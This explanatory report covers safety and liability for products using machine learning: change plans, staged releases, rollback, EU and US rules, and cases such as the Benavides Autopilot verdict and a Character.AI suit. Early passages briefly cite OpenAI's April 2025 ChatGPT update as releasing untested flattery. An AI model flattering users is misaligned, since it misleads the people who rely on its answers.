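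The reply is convincing only if the reviewer is independent and someone can delay the sale. It also helps if the people making the argument state in advance what would prove them wrong, such as the product failing to detect a single child in a daylight trial. A written argument for the April 2025 ChatGPT update that listed flattery as a hazard would have shown that the test result for it was missing, though OpenAI could still have released the model.

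## Controlling changes after sale

A safety case covers the version of the product that the maker tested. Suppose the mower company stages 3,000 crossings before launch, then updates the detector with a new model four times a year. By the following spring, owners have a detector that the company didn't test in any of those crossings. Repeating them all at ten minutes each would take 500 hours for each update.

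A maker can decide before the sale which changes it will make and how it will test them. It can also release each update gradually and stop if something goes wrong. The law may separately require a new assessment after certain changes.

### Change plans

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale, including software used to look for disease in images. A maker normally has to apply again before significantly changing an authorised device. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker get some future changes authorised along with the original product.

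In FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and installing them, and their likely effects. Take an invented program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs from one type of camera. Its plan might look like this:

- **The change.** The maker will retrain the model to accept photographs from a second type of camera.
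- **The method.** Specialists will label 2,000 photographs from each camera. The new model must detect at least 90 per cent of the diseased eyes in both sets, or the maker will not release it.
- **The effects.** Retraining could make the model worse with the first camera, which is why the maker tests both.

If the new model passes, the maker can release it without another application. If the maker wants the program to detect glaucoma as well, it has to apply again, because the plan did not cover a second disease. The FDA published the final guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the final guidance differed from the earlier draft mainly by covering AI-enabled software in general, not just machine learning.

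The main benefit is that the maker chooses the pass mark before it sees the results. A company that has spent six months on a new model will be tempted to find reasons to accept a disappointing score.

A plan can catch only the problems it tests for. OpenAI's April 2025 update would have passed any plan that tested mathematics and coding but not flattery. Small losses can also accumulate. If the plan lets each update lower the detection rate for diseased eyes by 0.5 percentage points, ten updates could lower it from 95 to 90 per cent without breaking the rule. The maker should therefore compare each new model with the original as well as with its predecessor.

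### Change plans for household goods

The mower company could write a similar plan. The plan might allow the company to retrain the detector on new images, but not to raise the threshold for stopping the blade. Each new model would have to complete 600 staged trials on many lawns without missing a child, and the company would withdraw an update after any confirmed failure to stop for a person.

The FDA's scheme is harder to copy than the plan itself. No US agency reviews a mower or a talking toy before sale, so the company would be bound only by its own promise and could drop the 600 trials when money ran short. A retailer or testing laboratory could hold the company to its plan, but only if it saw the results and could refuse the product.

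Cost is another obstacle. If each trial costs $100, testing one update costs $60,000. That is 30 cents per mower for a company with 200,000 mowers in use, but $30 per mower for a company with 2,000. Four updates a year would cost the smaller company $120 per mower, which is too much for a cheap product. It might do better to update less often, or to add a guard so that safety depends less on the detector.

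A toy company that rents its language model can't say in advance how the supplier will change the model, so its plan can only set tests that a new model must pass before the company switches to it.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the maker sends an update to a small share of its products, watches for problems, and then extends it to more. The size of the first group determines which problems the maker is likely to find.

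Suppose an update introduces a fault that occurs once per 100,000 device-days, where one device-day is one product in use for one day. If the faults are independent, the chance of seeing at least one is

1 − e^(−device-days ÷ 100,000)

where e is about 2.718.

| Devices with the update for one week | Device-days | Expected number of faults | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7,000 | 0.07 | 7% |
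| 10,000 | 70,000 | 0.7 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 700,000 | 7 | 99.9% |

With 10,000 devices, the company has about an even chance of missing the fault altogether in a week. If it sees no fault in those 70,000 device-days, it can conclude from the rule of three only that the rate is probably below one per 23,000 device-days, a limit more than four times the actual rate.

The larger group makes the fault almost certain to appear, but it exposes ten times as many households, and seven of them can be expected to experience it. That may be acceptable if the fault makes the mower stop for no reason, but not if it keeps the mower from stopping for a child.

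The company could instead leave the update on 10,000 devices for ten weeks, which gives the same 700,000 device-days and the same 99.9 per cent chance. This takes longer but limits the damage while the company works out what has happened. If the company needs three days to recognise the first report and halt the update, a group of 10,000 devices will have another 0.3 faults on average, compared with 3 for a group of 100,000 and 30 for a fleet of a million.

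The first group also has to resemble the other owners. Employees and keen volunteers use products differently from most people. Volvo's brake fault occurred only when a car coasted downhill for a long stretch, so a trial in a flat country would probably have missed it, however many cars took part.

### Monitoring and silent failures

The calculation assumes that the company learns of every fault, but many go unreported because the product does not record them and the owner has no reason to complain. For example, a mower might narrowly miss a child when no one is watching.

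If the company hears about only 1 fault in 20, the chance that it learns of the problem within a week falls from 50 to about 3 per cent with 10,000 devices, and from 99.9 to about 30 per cent with 100,000.

Reports can also mislead. Owners notice a mower that keeps stopping for shadows, but seldom notice one that has become worse at detecting people. An update that makes the mower less sensitive will reduce complaints and may look like an improvement. Even a fault that people report can get lost among ordinary complaints. If 10,000 mowers normally produce 20 complaints a week about failures to stop, mostly for garden furniture, the number will vary by four or five from week to week by chance. An average of 0.7 extra complaints a week would not stand out, so someone has to read the complaints as well as count them.

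A company can look for silent failures before it gives the new model control. In shadow mode, the new model scores each image while the old model still controls when the blade stops. The mower saves the images on which they disagree, and people check which model was right. This can reveal regressions without exposing anyone to them, but it can't reveal a child whom both models miss. It also requires a chip that can run two models and owners who agree to share pictures of their gardens with the company. A heat sensor would help with the shared misses by flagging warm objects where both models detected nothing.

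### Rollback

Rollback means restoring the previous version of the software. It is quickest when each product keeps a copy of that version, and some products return to it automatically if the new version fails to start. A mower that starts normally after an update but fails to detect children would not trigger this automatic rollback, so the company also needs a way to order a rollback and a rule for when to do so.

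Rolling back an update restores the old version's faults. If a mower update fixed a weakness at dusk but introduced one on wet grass, owners who have begun to mow at dusk are in danger again after the rollback, and the company has to tell them. Rollback may also remove a security fix sent in the same update, which is a good reason to send security fixes separately.

Restoring the old software is harder when a product learns in use. If a thermostat has spent a month adjusting its schedule under the new software, the old software may misread the stored settings. The company also has to save the settings from before the update, or return the product to its factory schedule. Engineers should therefore test the rollback before they release the update.

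### When the law requires a new assessment

Three EU laws matter most for household products. The General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), sets basic rules for consumer goods. The Machinery Regulation will apply to robot mowers and other machines from 20 January 2027. The AI Act, which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended in July 2026, sets rules for AI systems. For cars, many countries use *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE).

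| Rule | Main products | What prompts a new assessment |
|---|---|---|
| General Product Safety Regulation | Consumer goods, where no more specific EU safety law applies | A change that the original risk assessment did not foresee and that alters or increases the danger |
| Machinery Regulation | Machines, including robot mowers | An unplanned change that increases the danger enough to require new protective measures |
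| AI Act, as amended | High-risk AI in certain regulated products | A substantial modification or, for systems already on the market, a significant change of design |
| UN Regulation 156 | Vehicles that accept software updates | An update that affects something the authorities approved |
| US consumer product law | Most household goods | No general trigger |

#### General consumer goods in the EU

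The General Product Safety Regulation requires an assessment of a product to consider its "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" where they are relevant. Before selling a learning product, a company therefore has to consider how the product may change.

The rule on substantial modification is less useful because it applies to other firms that modify a product. If their changes make the product more dangerous, they take on the manufacturer's legal duties. The rule does not mention the manufacturer's own updates. The recitals of the European Union regulation, which explain the law but are not binding by themselves, cover those updates. Under these recitals, a software update that substantially modifies a product and affects its safety should have a new risk assessment, which the manufacturer would carry out itself.

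According to the recitals, a firm making a substantial modification also need not repeat tests on aspects of the product that it can show are unaffected. This is easy to show for a new handle but much harder for a retrained detector, since any of the detector's responses may have changed.

After sale, the manufacturer is legally required to keep its safety documents up to date and to act immediately if it has reason to believe that a product is dangerous. But these duties, like the rule on modification, do not apply to products that have their own EU safety legislation. That excludes mowers, which are regulated as machines, and probably most wireless products, which come under the law on radio equipment.

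#### Machinery

Under the Machinery Regulation, a change that the manufacturer planned is not a substantial modification. According to Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, an unplanned change counts only if it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and the risk is serious enough to require extra guards or similar measures. Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the legal manufacturer and must repeat the conformity process. The mower company's planned updates would usually fall outside this rule, even if one made the detector worse.

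The regulation relies more on assessment before sale. Most manufacturers can assess their own machines, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". *The new Machinery Regulation is published*, by the farm-machinery association CEMA, explains that the risk assessment for self-evolving machines has to cover behaviour after sale, and that the machines have to store data about the decisions of their safety software. An investigator could use those records to find out whether a detector had changed.

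#### The AI Act

The July 2026 amendment exempted machines from the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, the regulation's existing safety requirements still apply in full to machines with AI, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) points out.

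The AI Act's own requirements for high-risk AI in other products, such as toys and lifts, start on the same date. They apply mainly to safety components, a term the amendment narrows. A component performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, but not if it only assists the user or adds convenience. A company therefore has a reason to call its person-detector a navigation aid. That label may not exempt it, since White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reads the exemption as covering components whose failure creates no danger.

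The AI Act also allows something like a change plan. If a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, changes that its provider specified at the first assessment do not count as a substantial modification.

Systems on the market before August 2028 are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so if one unit was on sale before that date, the company can keep selling identical units afterwards.

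#### Vehicles

UN Regulation 156 mostly governs the carmaker's process. An approval authority audits the carmaker's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the carmaker records the purpose, the systems it may affect, whether the carmaker sought approval, and confirmation that the software passed its tests. The carmaker has to go back to the authority if, for example, earlier test results no longer cover the changed car.

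The company first judges whether an update affects the approval, and it has to consider only what the authority approved. Suppose a car with a new perception model still brakes for the dummies in the official test but detects fewer pedestrians in heavy rain than before. If the official test includes no rain, the approval may stand.

The rule took effect in stages. Since 7 July 2026 it has covered all new complete vehicles in the EU whose makers update approved features after registration, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a page from the UK's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency. A May 2026 proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, would let carmakers seek separate approvals for the software in registered cars and in new ones. In the United States, carmakers instead certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and seek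 a recall afterwards.

#### US household goods

The CPSC does not approve products before sale, and an update alone does not require anyone to reassess a product. The agency can act when it has evidence of a substantial hazard, whether the hazard was present at sale or introduced by an update.

Children's products are a partial exception. Their makers must have them tested again after a material change, which is one that could affect compliance with an existing children's safety rule. Those rules deal with dangers such as lead and small parts. A new language model in a talking bear affects neither, so the maker would not need a new test even if the bear began to explain how to light matches.

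### Does "self-evolving" include a model fixed at sale?

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving", and most learned components don't learn after sale. If the term covers only components that do, a company whose mower detects people with a model that stays fixed after sale can do the assessment itself, but if it covers every trained model that performs a safety function, the company needs an outside assessor.

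In *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, the testing and certification company Intertek argues for the broad reading, that the regulation covers systems that can adapt, regardless of when the learning took place. A model with fixed parameters could therefore count if its training lets it respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek would gain business from this reading, but the argument has some merit. A detector with fixed parameters can rely on shadows or miss a child sitting still, and its maker may be no better able to predict those failures than if the model were still learning.

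The wording favours the narrow reading. The regulation refers to self-evolving behaviour "using machine learning approaches", and if every trained model were self-evolving, the term "self-evolving" would add nothing. The duty to consider how such a machine will behave after sale also makes most sense if that behaviour can change. A fixed detector responds to new images, but a smoke sensor with a preset threshold also responds to new readings and would not normally be called self-evolving.

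The narrow reading leaves out a model that the company replaces every three months, because the model does not evolve by itself, yet the mower's behaviour changes as much as if it did. The European Commission's guide to the regulation may settle the question, although it won't be legally binding. By 11 November 2026, about ten weeks before the regulation applied, the editorial group for the Commission's guide had not fully approved its draft on AI safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

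### Would strict reapproval delay repairs?

Manufacturers can object that requiring a new assessment for every change would keep dangerous products in use while they waited for approval to repair them. Suppose a fault occurs once a day across a fleet of 100,000 mowers. Waiting 90 days for an outside assessment would allow 90 more faults than an immediate repair would.

Skipping the assessment has a cost too, because the repair may introduce a new fault:

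expected new faults = chance that the repair is faulty × new faults per day × days until the company notices

Suppose a faulty repair would cause five faults a day, and the assessment would have caught it. If owners complain and the company withdraws the repair after 30 days, it causes 150 new faults, and immediate release is better unless the chance of a faulty repair is above 60 per cent. If owners do not notice the problem and it lasts two years, the repair causes 3,650 new faults, and the assessment is worthwhile once that chance exceeds about 2.5 per cent. The manufacturers' objection is therefore strong for faults that owners would notice at once, but weak for those they would not, such as a detector missing more people.

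A company can often avoid the choice with a quick temporary measure, as the maker of the Jeep hybrids did. The mower company could stop all its mowers from running at dusk on the day it discovers the weakness, then take three months to test a new model. A change plan would shorten that wait, because an assessor would already have agreed to the tests.

The objection applies in particular to the AI Act's treatment of older products. A company whose product was on sale before August 2028 loses its exemption if it significantly changes the design, even to improve safety, so it may prefer a small patch to a thorough redesign. Legislators could exempt repairs, but they would have to define "repair" carefully, because Volvo's brake fault was introduced by a repair.

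## What incident records show, and who is liable

Some products will hurt people no matter how carefully their makers control changes. Injury records should show how often this happens, but they contain very little about household goods that use machine learning.

### Few recorded injuries

The consultants' 2024 update for the Office for Product Safety and Standards, which judged most harms theoretical, relied on desk research alone. Of the 11,536 entries in the OECD database they used, only four in more than six years concerned consumer products in the UK, and none involved the kinds of household goods they were studying. The UK entries included facial-recognition cameras in shops, bots that bought up toys for resale, and a program that generated pictures of beautiful people for a health and beauty company.

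More recent totals are much larger but include no separate figures for learned components. In March 2026, the OECD estimated that unsafe products of every kind could cause nearly 30,000 deaths and more than 5 million injuries a year in its member countries. Its recall portal held over 54,700 notices. As examples of harm from newer technology, the OECD cited e-scooters that braked abruptly because of software flaws and smart ovens that turned on after connectivity failures. Both faults could occur in products without a trained model.

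Injuries from learned components may really be rare. Most learned components in homes choose songs, wash cycles or cleaning routes, and few control a blade. Journalists are also quick to report deaths that involve AI, so the lack of any among the British entries is some evidence that such deaths are rare in Britain.

The evidence on less serious injuries is much weaker. The CPSC estimates injuries from a sample of hospital emergency departments, where staff record the type of product. If a robot mower cuts a toddler's foot, the record may look the same whether the camera missed the child, the bump sensor failed or someone lifted the machine. A cut foot is also unlikely to make the news, and the OECD database drew only on news reports.

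If 1 in 1,000 of the OECD's 5 million annual injuries involved a mistake by a learned component, there would be 5,000 such injuries a year. The database has only 167 consumer-product entries, some of which had nothing to do with a dangerous product, so it can't be used to tell whether there are 5,000 such injuries a year or 50.

Reporting rules strongly affect how many incidents appear in the records. NHTSA requires carmakers to report certain crashes in which driver assistance was on, and it reviewed 956 crashes in its Autopilot investigation. Makers of household goods must tell the CPSC about dangerous defects, but no rule requires them to state whether a machine-learning component was involved. Cars are also more dangerous than most household goods, so reporting rules explain only part of the difference in recorded incidents.

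CPSC staff have developed machine-learning models that classify products and fill in missing data, and they plan to add information from electronic health records. These changes could reveal a cluster of mower injuries sooner, but they cannot recover details that nobody recorded. Current records are decent evidence that household AI has not caused a wave of deaths, but they don't reliably show that injuries are rare.

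### Reconstructing an accident

After an injury, an investigator has to establish what the product did and why. For the camera-guided mower, the main questions would be these:

| Question | Evidence | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Which model was running? | The software version and a copy of the model | The mower installs an update after the accident |
| What did the sensors record? | Images and bump-sensor readings, with times | New recordings overwrite them |
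| What did the software decide? | Detection scores and commands to the blade | The mower never stored them |
| What had the mower learned? | Its threshold at the time | The owner resets it |

An engineer who has the exact images can replay the event on the same model and on a different one. Suppose the mower was moving at half a metre per second, its blade took two seconds to stop, and a newer model would have triggered a stop when the child was 1.4 metres away. The mower would have travelled only 1 metre before the blade stopped, so the newer model would have prevented the injury.

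Replaying a conversation with a talking toy is harder. The investigator needs the company's instructions, the earlier conversation, any stored notes and the supplier's exact model, which the supplier may have retired. Even then, the toy may give a different answer, so the investigator needs a recording or log to establish what it told the child.

#### The missing Tesla data

Investigators encountered several of these problems after a crash in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019. George McGee had Autopilot on in his Tesla Model S and was reaching for a dropped phone when the car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour. It hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo.

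Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that right after the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" showing what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre and left with files that a technician called corrupted. Tesla told the injured man and the dead woman's family that it did not have the snapshot.

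In 2024 their lawyers recovered the computers from the police and hired a hacker, who found the snapshot within minutes on a forensic copy. Tesla later told the court that the data had been on its servers all along. Its lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the data, but ordered the company to pay for recovering it.

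The snapshot showed that the car had detected a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian at about 116 feet. At 62 miles per hour, it would cover those distances in 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. If it had braked hard (at 7 metres per second squared) as soon as it detected the vehicle, it would have hit the SUV at about 15 miles per hour. If it had braked only when it detected the pedestrian, it would have hit the SUV at about 37. At 45 miles per hour, the limit Autopilot set on that road until McGee pressed the accelerator, it could have stopped in time from either distance.

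Both sides used this evidence. Tesla argued that McGee had plenty of time to react, and he did have a clear view of the junction for at least 1,000 feet (about 11 seconds). Opposing lawyers argued that the car failed to warn him that the road was ending. The machine-learning component had detected the danger, so the dispute was about what the rest of the system should have done.

Records can also help clear a manufacturer. After a Tesla Model 3 hit a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

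### When a recall erases the fault

In a conventional recall, a garage can keep the part it removes, but a software update may overwrite the old model. Every car affected by Tesla's faulty braking software of October 2021 had new software within three weeks. The quick replacement was good for safety, but anyone who examined one of those cars afterwards would have found software without the fault.

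Switching on a damaged product can put evidence at risk. In the Key Largo case, Tesla proposed powering up the Autopilot computer to see what data it held. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer working for the other side, warned that this would start automatic processes where the snapshot was stored, possibly including a software update.

If the maker archives every release, the old model still exists, but only the maker has a copy. The maker could give a regulator or testing laboratory a copy of each release, and block updates to any product involved in an injury. For a product that learns in use, the update also has to save the old settings, because the archive would contain the smoke alarm's original threshold of 0.50 but not the 0.80 that one household's alarm had reached.

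### The new European liability rules

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected in May 2026 from 9 December). An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

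The directive treats software as a product, including software that runs on a remote server. A digital service that a product needs for one of its functions, such as a voice assistant that controls appliances, counts as a component if the manufacturer supplies it or agrees to its use. A toy company and the supplier of its language model can therefore both be liable if the model is defective.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale, if it has one, and the foreseeable effects of other connected products, such as a motorised window in a room with a heater. If a product is meant to prevent damage, as a smoke alarm is, they must also consider any failure to do so.

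The recitals in the pre-publication text of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) go further on products that learn. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Also under the recitals, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children.

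#### Updates

A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after sale. It cannot use this defence if the product was still within its control and the defect came from software, an update or the lack of an update needed for safety. Under the recitals, a product stays within the maker's control while the maker can still send it updates.

Releasing a better model does not by itself prove that the old one was defective. If it did, a maker might delay a repair for fear of creating evidence against itself.

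A substantial modification or update after the directive's start date may bring an older product under the new rules, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). For example, a mower sold in 2025 could be covered after a major change to its detector in 2027.

Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on the market. Izquierdo Grau (2026) argues in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* that this limit does not suit products whose features keep changing. A substantial modification restarts the ten-year period, and continuous learning can count as one. But a smoke alarm that raises its threshold by 0.02 at a time may become dangerous without any single change being substantial.

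#### Evidence

If the mower injures a child and the family sues, presenting enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the camera images, the model's test results and its update history. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the company does not comply, the court presumes that the mower was defective.

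Sometimes the evidence is too technical for the family to prove a defect, a causal link or both, even after disclosure. The court must then presume whatever they cannot prove, provided they show that it is likely. They do not have to explain how the model works. The company can try to rebut each presumption.

The duty to disclose evidence covers only what the company has, so if a mower stores no images, the company has none to disclose. If safety law requires a product to keep records and the product cannot do so, the court presumes a defect. Without such a requirement, a company may be better off in court if its product records less, although its engineers will also learn less from accidents.

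#### National differences

EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, and five countries had made no known progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Finland and Sweden had proposed wording that might make the presumptions easier to obtain in technical cases.

Countries may also differ on whether a maker can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Finland will continue to exclude this defence, while Germany will keep it for most products. Makers of learned components may well try to use it, but under the directive the relevant knowledge includes what becomes available while the product is still within their control. A company that can still send updates therefore cannot rely only on what was known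 when it sold the mower.

### The Benavides verdict

In the United States, product liability is mainly a matter of state law. In the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), Judge Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the two tests Florida courts use for defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and not using it made the product unreasonably unsafe.

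A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its own design, as when a worker leaves out a bolt. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the court dismissed the manufacturing defect claim before trial, according to the defence lawyers Wood Smith Henning & Berman. Most people injured by a learned component would face the same difficulty. If every mower has the same weakness, the injured child's mower matches the design, so the family has to challenge the design.

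The case against Autopilot's design was that Tesla let drivers use it on roads it was not intended for, did too little to keep them attentive, and let them override its speed limit while it kept steering. Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and resumed using it.

Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible, and he admitted that it was his duty to drive safely. Bloom ruled that an accident can have more than one substantial cause and let the claim go to a jury. The couple had never agreed to supervise the car, and according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, this was the first time the victim was a third party.

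A failure-to-warn claim requires an inadequate warning that helped cause the injury, and makers need not warn of obvious dangers. Tesla said everyone knows it is dangerous to drive without looking at the road. Bloom considered the narrower question of whether it was equally obvious that drivers should not rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. Tesla's surveys had found that many consumers thought the name "Autopilot" meant the car could drive itself, so she left that question to the jury too.

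In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible for the crash. It awarded $19.5 million to the Benavides estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement. In February 2026 Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

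Tesla appealed. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to reverse the judgment or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce punitive damages to about $128 million. The case was still pending in August 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026).

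Under the new European directive, a third party's fault does not reduce what the maker owes the victim. The $42.6 million in compensation was Tesla's one-third share of a total of about $129 million. If a European court found the car defective and put the same value on the losses, the victims could claim the full amount from Tesla, which could then seek a contribution from McGee. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

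### Is a chatbot a product?

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the Character.AI chatbot app after her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company argued that its app was not a product. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed over defects in the app, but not over the ideas or expressions in its conversations. A missing age check would count as a defect in the app.

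Conway ruled at an early stage, when a court assumes the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective or had caused the death. In January 2026 the company and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with the family, so no jury or appeals court answered the question in that case.

A talking toy's words may be hard to separate from its design. If a toy bear tells a child how to light a match, the words cause the danger, but they result from the maker's choice of model, filter and instructions. A family suing the maker would have a better chance if their claim addressed the missing safeguard and not just the words.

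Lawyers also disagree about whether the European directive covers chatbots. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Product Liability Update for Consumer Products in the EU* (2024) treats chatbots and assistant apps as covered. Izquierdo Grau doubts that the directive covers advice from a stand-alone chatbot, such as medical advice to someone with a fever, because the recitals exclude information. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled on a newspaper that had wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. It held that printing the wrong health advice did not by itself make the newspaper a defective product.

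The broad reading seems stronger for the software itself, since the recitals include AI systems supplied over the internet and treat their developers as manufacturers. A chatbot also differs from a newspaper, which prints the same words for everyone, because it generates a reply to one person's question and its maker can design safeguards for that process. But the directive does not settle whether a wrong answer alone is a defect.

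### Makers' objections

In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber and other business groups argue that the Benavides verdict punishes Tesla for offering one useful technology without adding three more: a block on using Autopilot outside suitable roads, a camera to check the driver's attention, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. They say that such features were not standard in 2019, so consumers would not have expected them, and that no car of the time would have prevented the crash.

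The concern about hindsight is serious, and Florida law requires courts to judge a design by the knowledge available when the maker built the product. But a feature can be feasible before it is common. Since 2017, General Motors had sold a Cadillac with a hands-free system that used a camera to monitor the driver and worked only on mapped highways. Tesla's software already applied a lower speed limit away from highways, so it could distinguish types of road.

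The objection is stronger for braking, because a car that brakes for objects outside its lane may also brake for harmless ones. If a court considered only the crash that braking would have prevented, it would ignore the crashes that needless braking might cause.

The Chamber also calls large verdicts an "innovation tax" that will lead makers to abandon technologies that save lives. Abandoning a feature like automatic emergency braking, which halved some types of crash, would be a loss. The objection is weaker against claims about where Autopilot should work and how it should monitor drivers, because Tesla could have restricted Autopilot to highways and still sold it.
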